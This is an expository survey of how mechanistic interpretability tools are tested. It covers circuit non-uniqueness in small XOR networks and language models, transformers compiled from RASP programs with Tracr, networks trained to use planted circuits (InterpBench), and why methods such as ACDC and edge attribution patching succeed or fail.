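Enumerating the circuits in a trained network tests whether an answer is unique, but not whether it is correct. The correct outputs of an XOR network are known, but there is no independent record of how the network computes them to check the 85 circuits against. The full list does show that the exact run leaves the answer undetermined, which is an oracle failure for any tool that uses the same criteria and is meant to return a single circuit.

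Even if only one answer survived, it might not be right. In the 11-bit network, the exact run of the original tool returned only t and missed a and b.

A test on a real language model shows a similar gap. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answers multiple-choice questions about capital cities, and measured the effect of zeroing every subset of them. Zeroing all 12 cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effects carried over to rephrased and new questions.

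These are the usual signs that a group of neurons matters to a task. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values on other capital questions, the answer barely changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no evidence that they held anything specific to the question being asked. Checking all 4,096 subsets could not reveal this because the fault was using zero as the replacement value.

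Testing whether a tool's answer is correct requires a network with a known answer built in, such as a transformer whose weights are computed from a written program. But other circuits in the same network may work just as well. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) object in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that benchmarks with a built-in circuit rely on the assumption that only one explanation is correct. A tool that found an equally good alternative would score badly. In a network small enough to check every circuit, a researcher can look for such alternatives before scoring the tool's answer.

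### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that several valid explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but they add that having more than one explanation is a problem if the aim is understanding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes the pragmatic view, treating explanations as useful models rather than attempts to find the one true algorithm.

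How well this reply works depends on the use. In the four-unit network, either pair is enough to predict the output for every input. But a developer who zeroed p and q to remove the behaviour would find that the network still computed XOR, because r and s are enough to compute it. If the behaviour were a backdoor, the developer would need to know about both pairs to remove it.

Uniqueness also matters when an explanation is given to other people as evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts that several explanations may fit and considers the consequences when someone files an explanation as evidence instead of publishing it as research. It argues that circuit-level evidence does not hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis. It also describes a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third found both partly correct. An auditor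 who receives one circuit therefore needs to know whether other defensible choices in the analysis would have produced a different one.

### Stricter criteria

Another reply is that the criteria are too loose. Circuits are supposed to be small, so an obvious way to tighten the criteria is to demand minimality. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four versions of this demand and illustrate them with the six-component chain of XORs in which a one-at-a-time search keeps too much. The chain has 64 subsets of components, so it is easy to count how many satisfy each version:

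| Requirement | Circuits that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Same output as the full network on every input | 16 |
| Removing at least one of its components breaks it (quasi-minimal) | 16 |
| Removing any one component breaks it (locally minimal) | 8 |
| Removing any group of components breaks it (subset-minimal) | 5 |
| No working circuit has fewer components (cardinally minimal) | 1 |

The weakest version excludes nothing, while the strongest leaves one answer except when it fails to break a tie. In the four-unit network, for example, it cannot choose between the two pairs, because they are the same size and no single unit computes XOR.

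*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of non-uniqueness that help to explain the difference. In underspecification, the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations, and limiting the permitted explanations, for example to small ones, can help. In overdetermination, the network actually contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. The four-unit network is overdetermined. A rule that picked one pair would give a unique answer but leave out half of what the network does, so it is better to list both. More targeted interventions, such as zeroing one pair and then the other, show that both are there.

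An online series called *Which Circuit is it?* applied increasingly strict tests to small logic-gate networks, using a set-up similar to that of Méloux and colleagues. Its main example is an XOR network with two hidden layers of two units each. The series enumerated the subcircuits and first grouped them by which units they keep. Several groups gave the right output on all four inputs. The two leading candidates, numbered 34 and 44, also behaved like the full network when the inputs were noisy or far outside the normal range.

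*poking and editing the circuits*, the third part, tested interventions. When the experimenters changed units inside the subcircuit to other normal values, number 34 tracked the full network slightly better than number 44. Extreme values inside the subcircuit were uninformative because the units saturate and most candidates pass. Extreme values outside it disrupted the behaviour for every candidate, even though units outside a circuit should not matter. The experimenters preferred number 34 overall but considered the gap too small to settle the question.

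The fourth part, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, transplanted activations between runs on different inputs and calculated four scores. Two measure whether the subcircuit is enough to restore the original output and whether changing it destroys that output. Several candidates had perfect scores on both. The other two measure the same things for the rest of the network, and only number 34 had the top scores on these.

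That result settled which units to keep, but several sets of connections between those units scored the same, so even the stricter tests didn't identify a single circuit. Because nobody planted a circuit in this network, the experiment can't show that number 34 is the right choice of units, only that it does best on these scores. The results also depend on the network. In another XOR network, trained without noise, one candidate coped better with noisy inputs and a different one with inputs outside the normal range.

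General scientific standards offer another way to choose. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes ranking valid explanations by virtues, above all simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if its details can't easily be changed without spoiling it. These virtues don't guarantee that one explanation will rank highest. Simplicity, for example, gives no obvious reason to prefer either reading of the circuit with units m and n.

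### Are toy networks unusual?

A third reply is that we can learn little about language models from tiny logic networks. Chen and colleagues make a version of this point about the study by Méloux and colleagues, which used simple tasks and a different notion of a circuit from the one common in transformer research. But Chen and colleagues also found non-uniqueness in GPT-2.

Chen and colleagues searched for a circuit on the Mary-and-John task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections. They share only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either, which is close to the overlap expected by chance. Each circuit gets every example right when all other connections are set to zero. This kind of search can show that different circuits work, but it can't count them as enumeration can.

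Unlike the two pairs in the four-unit network, neither of these circuits simply takes over when the other is removed. Removing the first circuit's connections from GPT-2 leaves about 93% of the second's in place, yet accuracy falls to about 46%, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. The search was designed to find circuits with this property. It makes the behaviour easier to disable than in the four-unit network, because removing either circuit is enough.

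Yavuz applied exhaustive search to real language models by limiting it to 12 selected neurons at a time. Yavuz used questions that take two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied the neurons' activations from a run on the first step alone into a run on the full question. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", to the right one.

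Changing the model's preferred answer rarely required all 12 neurons. In the *Lion King* example, the smallest subset that changed it had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model initially favoured the right answer by a small margin, but in only 4 of the 13 where the margin was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large margins after seeing some of the results, so this pattern is tentative. The test identifies neurons that can redirect an answer, whereas Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits that can produce it.

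Different circuits may still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this on five Pythia language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy sequences, so that after A B C D and later A B C, the next item should be D. The items came from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, plus a mixed set. The experimenters ran the ACDC search three times for each of the five sets in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

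The models may handle rare and common items in similar ways, even though the circuits found for them had different connections. Connections found for one band also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activations were also interchangeable between bands. Even repeated searches on the same band returned different circuits that did the same job.

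To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the experimenters trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that the rules used different components in six of the models, and the tests then detected differences in both structure and function. The finding for Pythia therefore probably reflects the copying task rather than insensitive tests, although the tests could still have missed differences in how a single component handles rare and common items.

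## Transformers compiled from a known program

Enumerating the circuits in a trained network can't show which one is right. Researchers know the mechanism of a compiled transformer in advance because they write a program first and compute the network's weights from it.

### A language shaped like a transformer

Most compiled transformers start from a program in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. Each variable in RASP holds one value for every position in the input. The two built-in variables are `tokens`, which holds the input items, and `indices`, which holds their positions, counted from 0. The programmer builds everything else from two kinds of operation that correspond to the two kinds of layer in a transformer.

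Elementwise operations compute a new value at each position from the values already at that position, as a feed-forward layer does. For example, testing whether each token equals "x" turns x a c x into 1 0 0 1.

The select and aggregate operations move information between positions, as an attention head does. Select compares every pair of positions and marks those that meet a condition. Aggregate then averages a variable over the marked positions. If a variable holds 10, 20 and 30, and one position selects the first two, that position receives 15.

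RASP has the same limits as a transformer. For instance, a RASP program cannot repeat a step until some condition holds, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues could therefore work out how many layers and heads were enough for a given program, but they did not compute the weights.

### From three lines to a set of weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) of Google DeepMind automated that last step with a compiler called *Tracr*. Their main example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are x. With two of the variables renamed, it reads:

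```
is_x     = (tokens == "x")
so_far   = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

Suppose the only tokens are x, a and c, and every input has five of them. On the input x a x x c, the variables take these values:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | x | x | c |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Positions selected | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 0–4 |
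| fraction | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 |

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of which operations depend on which. Here, is_x depends on the tokens, and fraction depends on is_x and the positions.
2. It works out what values each variable can take. The variable is_x can be 0 or 1, and with five positions there are 11 possible fractions.
3. It translates each operation separately. The test for x becomes a small feed-forward block that works as a lookup table, and the select and aggregate pair becomes an attention head.
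4. It assigns each block to a layer that comes after everything the block depends on. Tracr's transformers alternate between attention and feed-forward layers, starting with attention. The test for x therefore goes into the first feed-forward layer and the averaging into the second attention layer. The other two layers do nothing.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, which is the list of numbers at each position that all layers read from and add to.
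6. It writes the blocks out as the weight matrices of a standard transformer, without the rescaling step called layer normalisation.

The fifth step uses two encodings. A categorical variable gets one direction for each possible value, with a 1 in the direction of the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single direction and is stored as a quantity along it. The example needs 12 directions, all at right angles to each other: three for the tokens, one for a marker that starts every input, five for the positions, one that always holds 1, and one each for is_x and fraction.

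The attention head needs an extra step because real attention always gives every position some weight. Tracr gives selected positions a score of 1, the start marker 1/2 and all other positions 0, then multiplies the scores by 100. An unselected position then gets about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the weight of a selected one, and the start marker about 2 × 10⁻²². The resulting error is so small that it is lost to rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic.

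### All 243 inputs

A compiled transformer that reads five tokens from a three-token vocabulary has 3⁵ = 243 possible inputs. A tester can run them all, ablate every component on each one, and copy activations between all 59,049 ordered pairs. The tester also knows the mechanism, so any wrong answer the tool gives must come from its logic or from a mistake in the answer key.

An answer key can be wrong because the correct circuit depends on the kind of ablation. One connection carries the input directly to the averaging head, which uses it only for position information, since is_x arrives separately from the feed-forward layer. If the tester zeroes this connection, all the attention scores become equal. The head then averages over all five tokens and the start marker, so every position outputs the total number of x's divided by 6. This makes at least one position wrong on each of the 211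 inputs that contain an x. But if the tester resamples the connection, replacing its value with the one from another input, no output changes for any of the 59,049 pairs of inputs, because the positions are the same in every input. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

This problem affected the first tests of automatic circuit discovery on compiled models. In April 2023, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested three methods on two Tracr programs, the fraction program and one that reverses a list. A method scored 1 if it ranked every connection in the answer key above every other connection. When ACDC replaced activations with those from altered inputs (resampling), it scored 0.679 on the fraction program and 0.200 on the reversal program. When it replaced them with zeros, it scored 1.000 on both.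 A reader could easily have concluded that ACDC's logic fails under resampling.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) traced the low scores to the answer key, which listed the connections that matter under zero ablation, while the methods had used resampling. All three methods recovered both circuits perfectly when scored against a key for resampling. Miller and colleagues had also changed two of the methods to rank connections instead of whole components, as ACDC already did, so the new key may not explain all of the improvement in those two.

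*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) also reported that another method recovered both circuits perfectly. By mid-2024, therefore, these two programs could no longer show which of the leading methods was best.

Compiled models can also show whether a test distinguishes mechanisms that produce identical outputs. In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) compiled two different programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". Their outputs match at all 98 positions in the 30 possible inputs, which are strings of one to four letters. Lžičař then ablated four intermediate variables, whose locations are known from the compiler, and tested which pairs of directions in the residual stream could account for the effects.

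The correct pair accounted for each effect with no error beyond rounding. Pairs belonging to other variables in the program had errors of at least 0.67, but the best of 500 random pairs had errors of only 0.009 to 0.058. At the programs' final outputs, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct one. When each candidate could mix its two directions freely, the correct pair also lost its advantage in three of the four intermediate cases. Even with every input available, the test could identify the right mechanism only for some choices of intervention.

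### More programs and other compilers

Two programs are too few for a benchmark, and RASP is awkward to write. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 RASP programs and their compiled transformers, the largest of which has 2.7 million parameters. Language models wrote some of the programs, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the rest by hand. GPT-4-turbo, the best model at the time, got 57 of 101 test programs right, although it solved 96% of the same tasks in Python.

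Each program had to compile and run, give the right output on 1,000 test inputs, pass Tracr's own checks, and give the right output on the same inputs after compilation. These checks use a sample, so they can miss rare errors. A tester who wants to rule out errors can shorten the inputs enough to check every possible one.

*Spec2Weights* (2026) lists several later compilers, including ALTA and the Neural Compiler, which turns programs in a Scheme-like language into fixed network modules. Other compilers build a known mechanism into an existing language model. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes two that compile a processor into Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion parameters. A tester could check whether a tool finds the processor among the learned weights, but would have no known mechanism to check the tool's findings against in the rest of the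 model.

AI agents can now write weights without a compiler. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents set every weight in code, with no training allowed. On 13 algorithmic tasks such as sorting and multiplication, all 26 runs with the strongest agent reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. One network finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the pair with their difference and the smaller number. It does this with a block of three units, repeated 1,000 times.

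A tester can work out a compiled network's mechanism from its program, but has to rely on an agent's description of a network the agent built. Mehta and colleagues tested such descriptions by giving a new session of the agent a description of each network, at most 200 words long, and asking it to rebuild the network. Every rebuilt network for the algorithmic tasks was fully accurate. The rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with about 2,000 times for networks built without a description, so the descriptions conveyed much of the design as well as the task.

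Mehta and colleagues warn that perfect test scores do not guarantee correct outputs on every input. For the common-divisor network, someone could test every input, because there are at most a million pairs of numbers with up to three digits.

### What a pass or a failure shows

Compiled weights are unnaturally tidy, since most are zero and the variables do not overlap. Networks written by agents can be just as sparse. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a game-playing network in which only 815 of 20,486 weights are nonzero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that Tracr models are readable because of the compiler, not because of training. Lindner and colleagues therefore call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar".

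A tool may pass only because of how the compiled model lays out its variables. For example, a tool that examines one coordinate of the residual stream at a time and reports what it tracks will immediately find is_x in the 12-direction model, because is_x has its own coordinate. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream to make such models harder to read. If the weights are adjusted to match, the outputs and the effect of zeroing any component stay the same, but each coordinate now mixes several variables. A tool that passes before the rotation but fails after it was relying on the original layout.

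Rotation leaves the variables at right angles, but learned networks are thought to store more features than they have dimensions, in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Lindner and colleagues produced superposition by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions while keeping every other weight fixed. They trained the matrix to make the compressed model match the original's output and its activations after each layer.

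The fraction model had 14 dimensions because its vocabulary was larger than the one above. Compressing it to 6 caused almost no loss of performance. When compressed to 8, it mostly kept separate directions for the token x, is_x and the fraction. It discarded the other letters, which the task doesn't need, and stored the positions in overlapping directions.

Compression can also change a model's mechanism. A compressed sorting model remained almost perfectly accurate, but its activations had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean the same direction. The original model used a separate direction for each position a number could be sorted into, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single quantity. The original program was therefore no longer an exact ground truth for the compressed model.

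A pass is also evidence only about the kinds of structure that the programs contain. The fraction program has no backup components, so a tool that ablates one component at a time can pass that test and still miss a and b in the 11-bit network. To test whether a tool finds backups, a tester has to write them into the program and make sure the compiler keeps both copies.

Researchers disagree about what it means when a method fails on a compiled transformer. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that any method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret the simpler compiled ones, so failure would count seriously against the method. Lindner and colleagues allow that some methods may fail because they depend on features that only trained models have.

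Gradient estimates of importance could fail on a compiled transformer. In the reversal program, each position gives almost all its attention to one other position. The slope of an attention weight w with respect to its score is proportional to w(1 − w), which is close to zero when w is close to 1. A gradient estimate would therefore assign almost no importance to the position information, even though zeroing it would ruin the output. Learned attention is often less extreme, so the same estimate may work better in trained models.

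Replacing the gradient approximation with real ablations shows whether the approximation caused the error. If the tool's answer is still wrong after a test that uses every input, exact ablations and a matching answer key, the tool's logic fails on at least one transformer. The tool might still work on learned weights, but its developers would need to identify which property of those weights it depends on. They could then add that property to a compiled model and repeat the test.

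### Programs recovered from trained transformers

How much these results matter for learned models depends partly on whether training produces similar algorithms. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on tasks for which they had written RASP programs, then compared the transformers' attention patterns with those of the programs. For counting how often each token occurs, the patterns matched closely. For reversing a list, the second layer matched, but the first seemed to compute the list's length differently. For sorting, the program needs two layers, yet one-layer transformers averaged 99.0% accuracy. They apparently counted how often each token occurred and produced the sorted list from the counts, which is possible because the set of tokens was limited.

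In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract a program from a trained transformer. They first translate the transformer into a more flexible dialect of RASP. The translation is exact if each layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear operation, but the program can be enormous. They then remove every part that has little effect on the output and replace learned matrices with simple standard operations where possible. They count the extraction as a success if the simplified program gives the same answer as the transformer on at least 90% of inputs.

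One four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines, and pruning removed all but three. The remaining three lines count the tokens and output the one with the highest count.

The method succeeded only on tasks where models could handle longer inputs than those they were trained on. Earlier work such as *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) had argued that transformers can easily represent functions with short RASP programs, and researchers conjectured that models generalise to longer inputs on such tasks. Huang and colleagues trained small models on inputs of up to 50 items and tested them on up to 150. The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where models generalised and on none of the three where they did not. For formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules, it succeeded on 9 of the 14 where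 models generalised and on none of the other three.

These results suggest that some trained transformers carry out the kind of short algorithm people compile, though their weights look quite different. The algorithms can also differ in detail. For each number, the Tracr sorting program counts how many others are smaller, then it moves all the numbers into place at once. The recovered program writes the sorted list one number at a time, each time favouring the smallest number larger than the last. The tasks were set up differently, which may partly explain this.

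A recovered program can disagree with the model on up to a tenth of inputs, so it is not ground truth. Failures to recover a program are also ambiguous. Huang and colleagues argue that models that don't generalise probably contain no short program, but acknowledge that their method can sometimes miss one that exists. Compiled models could help, because a model compiled from a short program certainly contains one. If the method failed on such a model, the method would be at fault.

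### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Several explanations may fit one network, so testing whether two networks use the same algorithm can be easier than identifying the algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026) developed such a test in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They make a variant of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether the variant's internal activations are more similar to those of its own original or to those of the other network. If both networks use the same algorithm, the two outcomes should be about equally common, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0.5 if three quarters of the variants are closer to their own original, and 0 if all of them are.

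They calibrated the test on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each using a technique from InterpBench, a set of networks trained to use a planted circuit. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

Networks that shared a program had high scores. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting programs. So the test detected broad similarities as well as exact matches, even though all the networks do the same task. These comparisons used samples because ten numbers allow ten billion possible lists. A version with five numbers would have only 3,125, few enough to test every list.

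The result also shows that a compiled model is only one of many sets of weights that can run the same program. A tool that passes on the compiled version may fail on some of the variants. Testing the tool on all 100 would show how much it depends on the compiler's layout.

Sun and Toneva also applied the test to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the Mary-and-John task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. These scores agree with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. But those studies used interpretability tools to find the circuits, so the agreement is weaker evidence than the results on the six known programs.

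## Networks trained to use a planted circuit

A compiled transformer has a known mechanism but unnatural weights. Researchers can get more natural weights by training a network as usual while penalising it whenever it departs from a circuit they chose in advance, called a planted circuit. This circuit is a reliable answer key only to the extent that the training worked, so the researchers also have to check that the network uses it.

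### Training on swapped activations

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which turns interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) from a test into a training target. The researcher starts with a program P and a network N, and assigns each variable V of the program to some of the network's components, written Π(V). Training then repeatedly makes the same swap in both and penalises any difference between the two outputs. If swap(P, b, s, V) stands for the program's output on a base input b with V set to its value on a source input s, then:

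interchange loss = Σ Loss(swap(P, b, s, V), swap(N, b, s, Π(V)))

The sum runs over pairs of inputs, and Loss measures how far apart two outputs are.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, pointed out a gap in this method. Training only ever swaps components that belong to the circuit, so the other components are free to take part in the computation. Their example is a network with three components that should compute 3x + 2 using only one of them. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that the output is the sum of these three:

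- c1 = 3x, which is in the circuit
- c2 = x + 2, which is outside it
- c3 = −x, which is also outside it

The x in c2 and the −x in c3 cancel, so the network's output is always correct. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping c1 gives 15 + 3 − 1 = 17. The program also gives 17 for an input of 5, so the interchange loss is zero. But swapping c2 gives 3 + 7 − 1 = 9, when the correct output for the base is 5. A discovery tool that reported c2 would therefore be correct, but would be scored as wrong against the answer key.

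Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second loss in what they call strict interchange intervention training. It swaps a component U from outside the circuit and penalises any change from y_b, the correct output for the base:

strictness loss = Σ Loss(y_b, swap(N, b, s, U))

This penalises both c2 and c3, since swapping c3 gives 1 instead of 5. A third loss compares the network's output with y_b when nothing is swapped.

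The original strictness loss swaps one outside component at a time. Like the one-at-a-time tool in the 11-bit network, it can miss a component's effect if a second outside component compensates for the first. To discourage such compensation in 69 models they added later, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random set of about half the outside components together.

### The InterpBench models

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers, 85 of which implement RASP programs compiled with Tracr. The other implements a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers proposed for the Mary-and-John task. The main comparison of discovery methods used 16 of the program-based models.

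The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so some heads have no role in the circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained each of the 16 until it scored 100% on IIA and on strict IIA, which is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. Both scores come from a random validation sample, so they do not rule out rare exceptions. In the model that computes the fraction of x's, swapping one component outside the circuit still changed about 9% of outputs by 0.05 or more.

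The strictness loss clearly reduced the effect of components outside the planted circuit. In models trained without it, several of these components had large effects on the output, even though IIA was 100%.

To check how realistic the models were, Gupta and colleagues compared them with small transformers trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. For the fraction program, they measured the divergence between each model's weight distribution and that of the ordinary transformer, where 0 means the distributions are identical. The divergence was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the model with the planted circuit.

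Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC on all three kinds of model, ablated whatever it rejected, and recorded how accuracy changed as ACDC became more selective. Across five tasks, the planted models' accuracy correlated with the ordinary models' accuracy at 0.80 on average, compared with 0.57 for the compiled models. Models trained without the strictness loss reached 0.86, so strictness may make models slightly less realistic, though Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to interpret. All of these comparisons use small networks that do one task, so they show little about whether planted models resemble a language model.

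The alternative to planting a circuit is to use one that people worked out by hand, but a tool that disagrees with such a circuit could be right. Gupta and colleagues examined the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 by resampling the model's components one at a time on 10,000 sentences. Components in the published circuit had an average effect of 0.028, compared with 0.009 for those outside it, on a scale where 1 means that every output changes. However, some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it.

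### Five discovery methods compared

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on the 16 models:

- ACDC works backwards from the output, ablating one connection at a time and discarding those that make little difference.
- Node-level subnetwork probing learns a mask over components by gradient descent, with a penalty for keeping too many.
- Edge-level subnetwork probing does the same for connections.
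- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of ablating each connection from a gradient.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues developed, averages gradients at several points between the original input and an altered one.

The score for each model was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is roughly the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random connection from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. ACDC did best overall:

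| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Node-level subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |

The effect size is the chance that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model beats the other method's score on a randomly chosen model, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

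The clearest benefit of planted circuits is the result for node-level probing. In the original ACDC paper, which used a few tasks and mostly hand-found circuits, the two methods had seemed about equally good.

ACDC and EAP-IG did not differ significantly, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but 16 models are too few to support that conclusion. The effect size for EAP-IG is slightly larger than the one for edge-level probing, which did reach significance. ACDC was not always ahead, and on a program that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, it did worse than every method except EAP.

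### Why plain EAP did badly

EAP came last by a wide margin. When Gupta and colleagues inspected the models, they found very small gradients and suggested that training to 100% on both measures might be the cause. So EAP's logic, its gradient approximation, or an unusual property of the test bed could have caused the failure.

When a model is perfectly trained, a gradient can greatly underestimate the effect of ablating a connection. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and favours the right one by a margin z. The usual training loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), and its slope has size 1/(1 + e^z). If z is 10 and ablating one connection would change it to −10, the loss would rise by 10. But the slope at z = 10 is only 0.000045, so multiplying it by the change in margin gives an estimated rise of 20 × 0.000045, or about 0.0009. Averaging the slope at margins of 8, 4, 0, −4 and −8 gives 0.5, which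 leads to the correct estimate of 20 × 0.5 = 10. EAP-IG works in a similar way, but it blends inputs instead of setting the margin directly.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which introduced EAP, describes the extreme version of this problem, in which the gradient is zero and the method cannot work. This always happens if the score is the divergence between the ablated output and the original one, because that divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been ablated.

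But small gradients alone do not explain a bad ranking. In the two-answer case, the factor 1/(1 + e^z) scales every connection's estimate equally, so the order on any one input stays the same. The order can change when EAP averages over inputs, because an input with a margin of 5 counts nearly 150 times as much as one with a margin of 10. Saturated attention, as in the compiled reversal program, can also change the order, because it erases the estimates for some connections but not others.

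Two further runs would separate the explanations. The first replaces each gradient estimate with a real ablation of that connection, keeping the models, inputs, score and answer key the same. If the ranking is still bad, the fault is in judging connections one at a time, and if it becomes good, the fault is in the approximation. The second run applies EAP to networks that have the same planted circuits but stopped training earlier. If EAP ranks their connections well, the approximation fails because of how far the training went, and the result may not carry over to other models.

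Gupta and colleagues' own results come close to the first run. EAP and EAP-IG used the same scores and both evaluate connections separately, so the large gap between their results suggests that the gradient approximation is at fault. EAP-IG only reduces this problem. According to *EAP-GP* (2025), EAP-IG's straight path between the two inputs can still pass through regions where the gradient is almost zero, and a path adapted to the model avoids them.

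Mueller and colleagues did use real ablations, on a model they trained to use a planted circuit for the Mary-and-John task. Surprisingly, exact ablation of each connection scored an AUROC of 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random rankings, while EAP, which approximates ablation, scored 0.73. This might suggest a fault in the method's logic that the approximation happens to hide. Mueller and colleagues point to the limits of judging connections separately, but they also note that they used fewer examples for exact ablation because it is slow, so the test changed both the method and the amount of data. Too few examples would normally push a score towards that of a random ranking, not below it, so a shortage of data is probably not the whole explanation. Running exact ablation on the same examples as EAP would show how much of the low score is due to the shortage.

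Later reruns also make EAP look better than it did in 2024. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested it on the same 16 models and the Mary-and-John model. They counted missing and extra connections as errors, which averaged 3.61 for EAP and 2.98 for EAP-IG. Around three quarters of the errors were missing connections. Three repeated trials gave the same count on 11 of the 16 models, so run-to-run noise was not the main problem.

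In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) reran all five methods on a different set of 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench. EAP had a median AUROC of 0.960, just behind EAP-IG at 0.975 and ACDC at 0.979, and well ahead of both kinds of subnetwork probing. Its mean was only 0.896, which suggests that it failed badly on a few models. Tan and colleagues also used validation data to choose between signed and absolute scores for each method, so the improvement could come from the scoring as well as from the models. When they calculated AUROC from circuits of ten fixed sizes instead of every possible cutoff, EAP-IG overtook ACDC and had the highest median.

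The best-supported diagnosis is therefore an approximation failure whose severity depends on the model and the scoring. A tester can check for this failure without running every ablation by using Zhang and Wang's proposed reliability score, which divides the size of the curvature correction by the size of the gradient estimate. A score near 1 or above is a warning not to trust the estimate, and in the two-answer case the score is about 10. A single correction would raise that estimate only from 0.0009 to 0.01, while the true effect is 10, so the tester would need several smaller steps or a real ablation.

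### Conditions on the answer key

The strictness loss requires that swapping an outside component makes no difference, but it lets the component contribute a constant. In the 3x + 2 example, c1 = 3x, c2 = 2 and c3 = 0 would satisfy every loss. Replacing c2 with its value on another input, or with its average, changes nothing because it is always 2, but setting it to zero makes every output wrong.

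Some of the 16 models behave in this way. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components outside the circuit with their averages, one at a time, the effects were zero or close to it in every model. Zeroing these components also changed nothing in eight models, and in six others zeroing any one of them changed at most about 11% of outputs. The effects were much larger in the remaining two models. In one of these, which compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far, zeroing an outside component changed a median of 75% of outputs. In one of the six, a spam detector, zeroing one outside component changed 10% of outputs, although zeroing the components inside the circuit changed nothing.

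Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be "entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The answer key holds for resampling and mean ablation of single components, but for some of the models, a tool that uses zero ablation needs a different key, as with the compiled fraction program.

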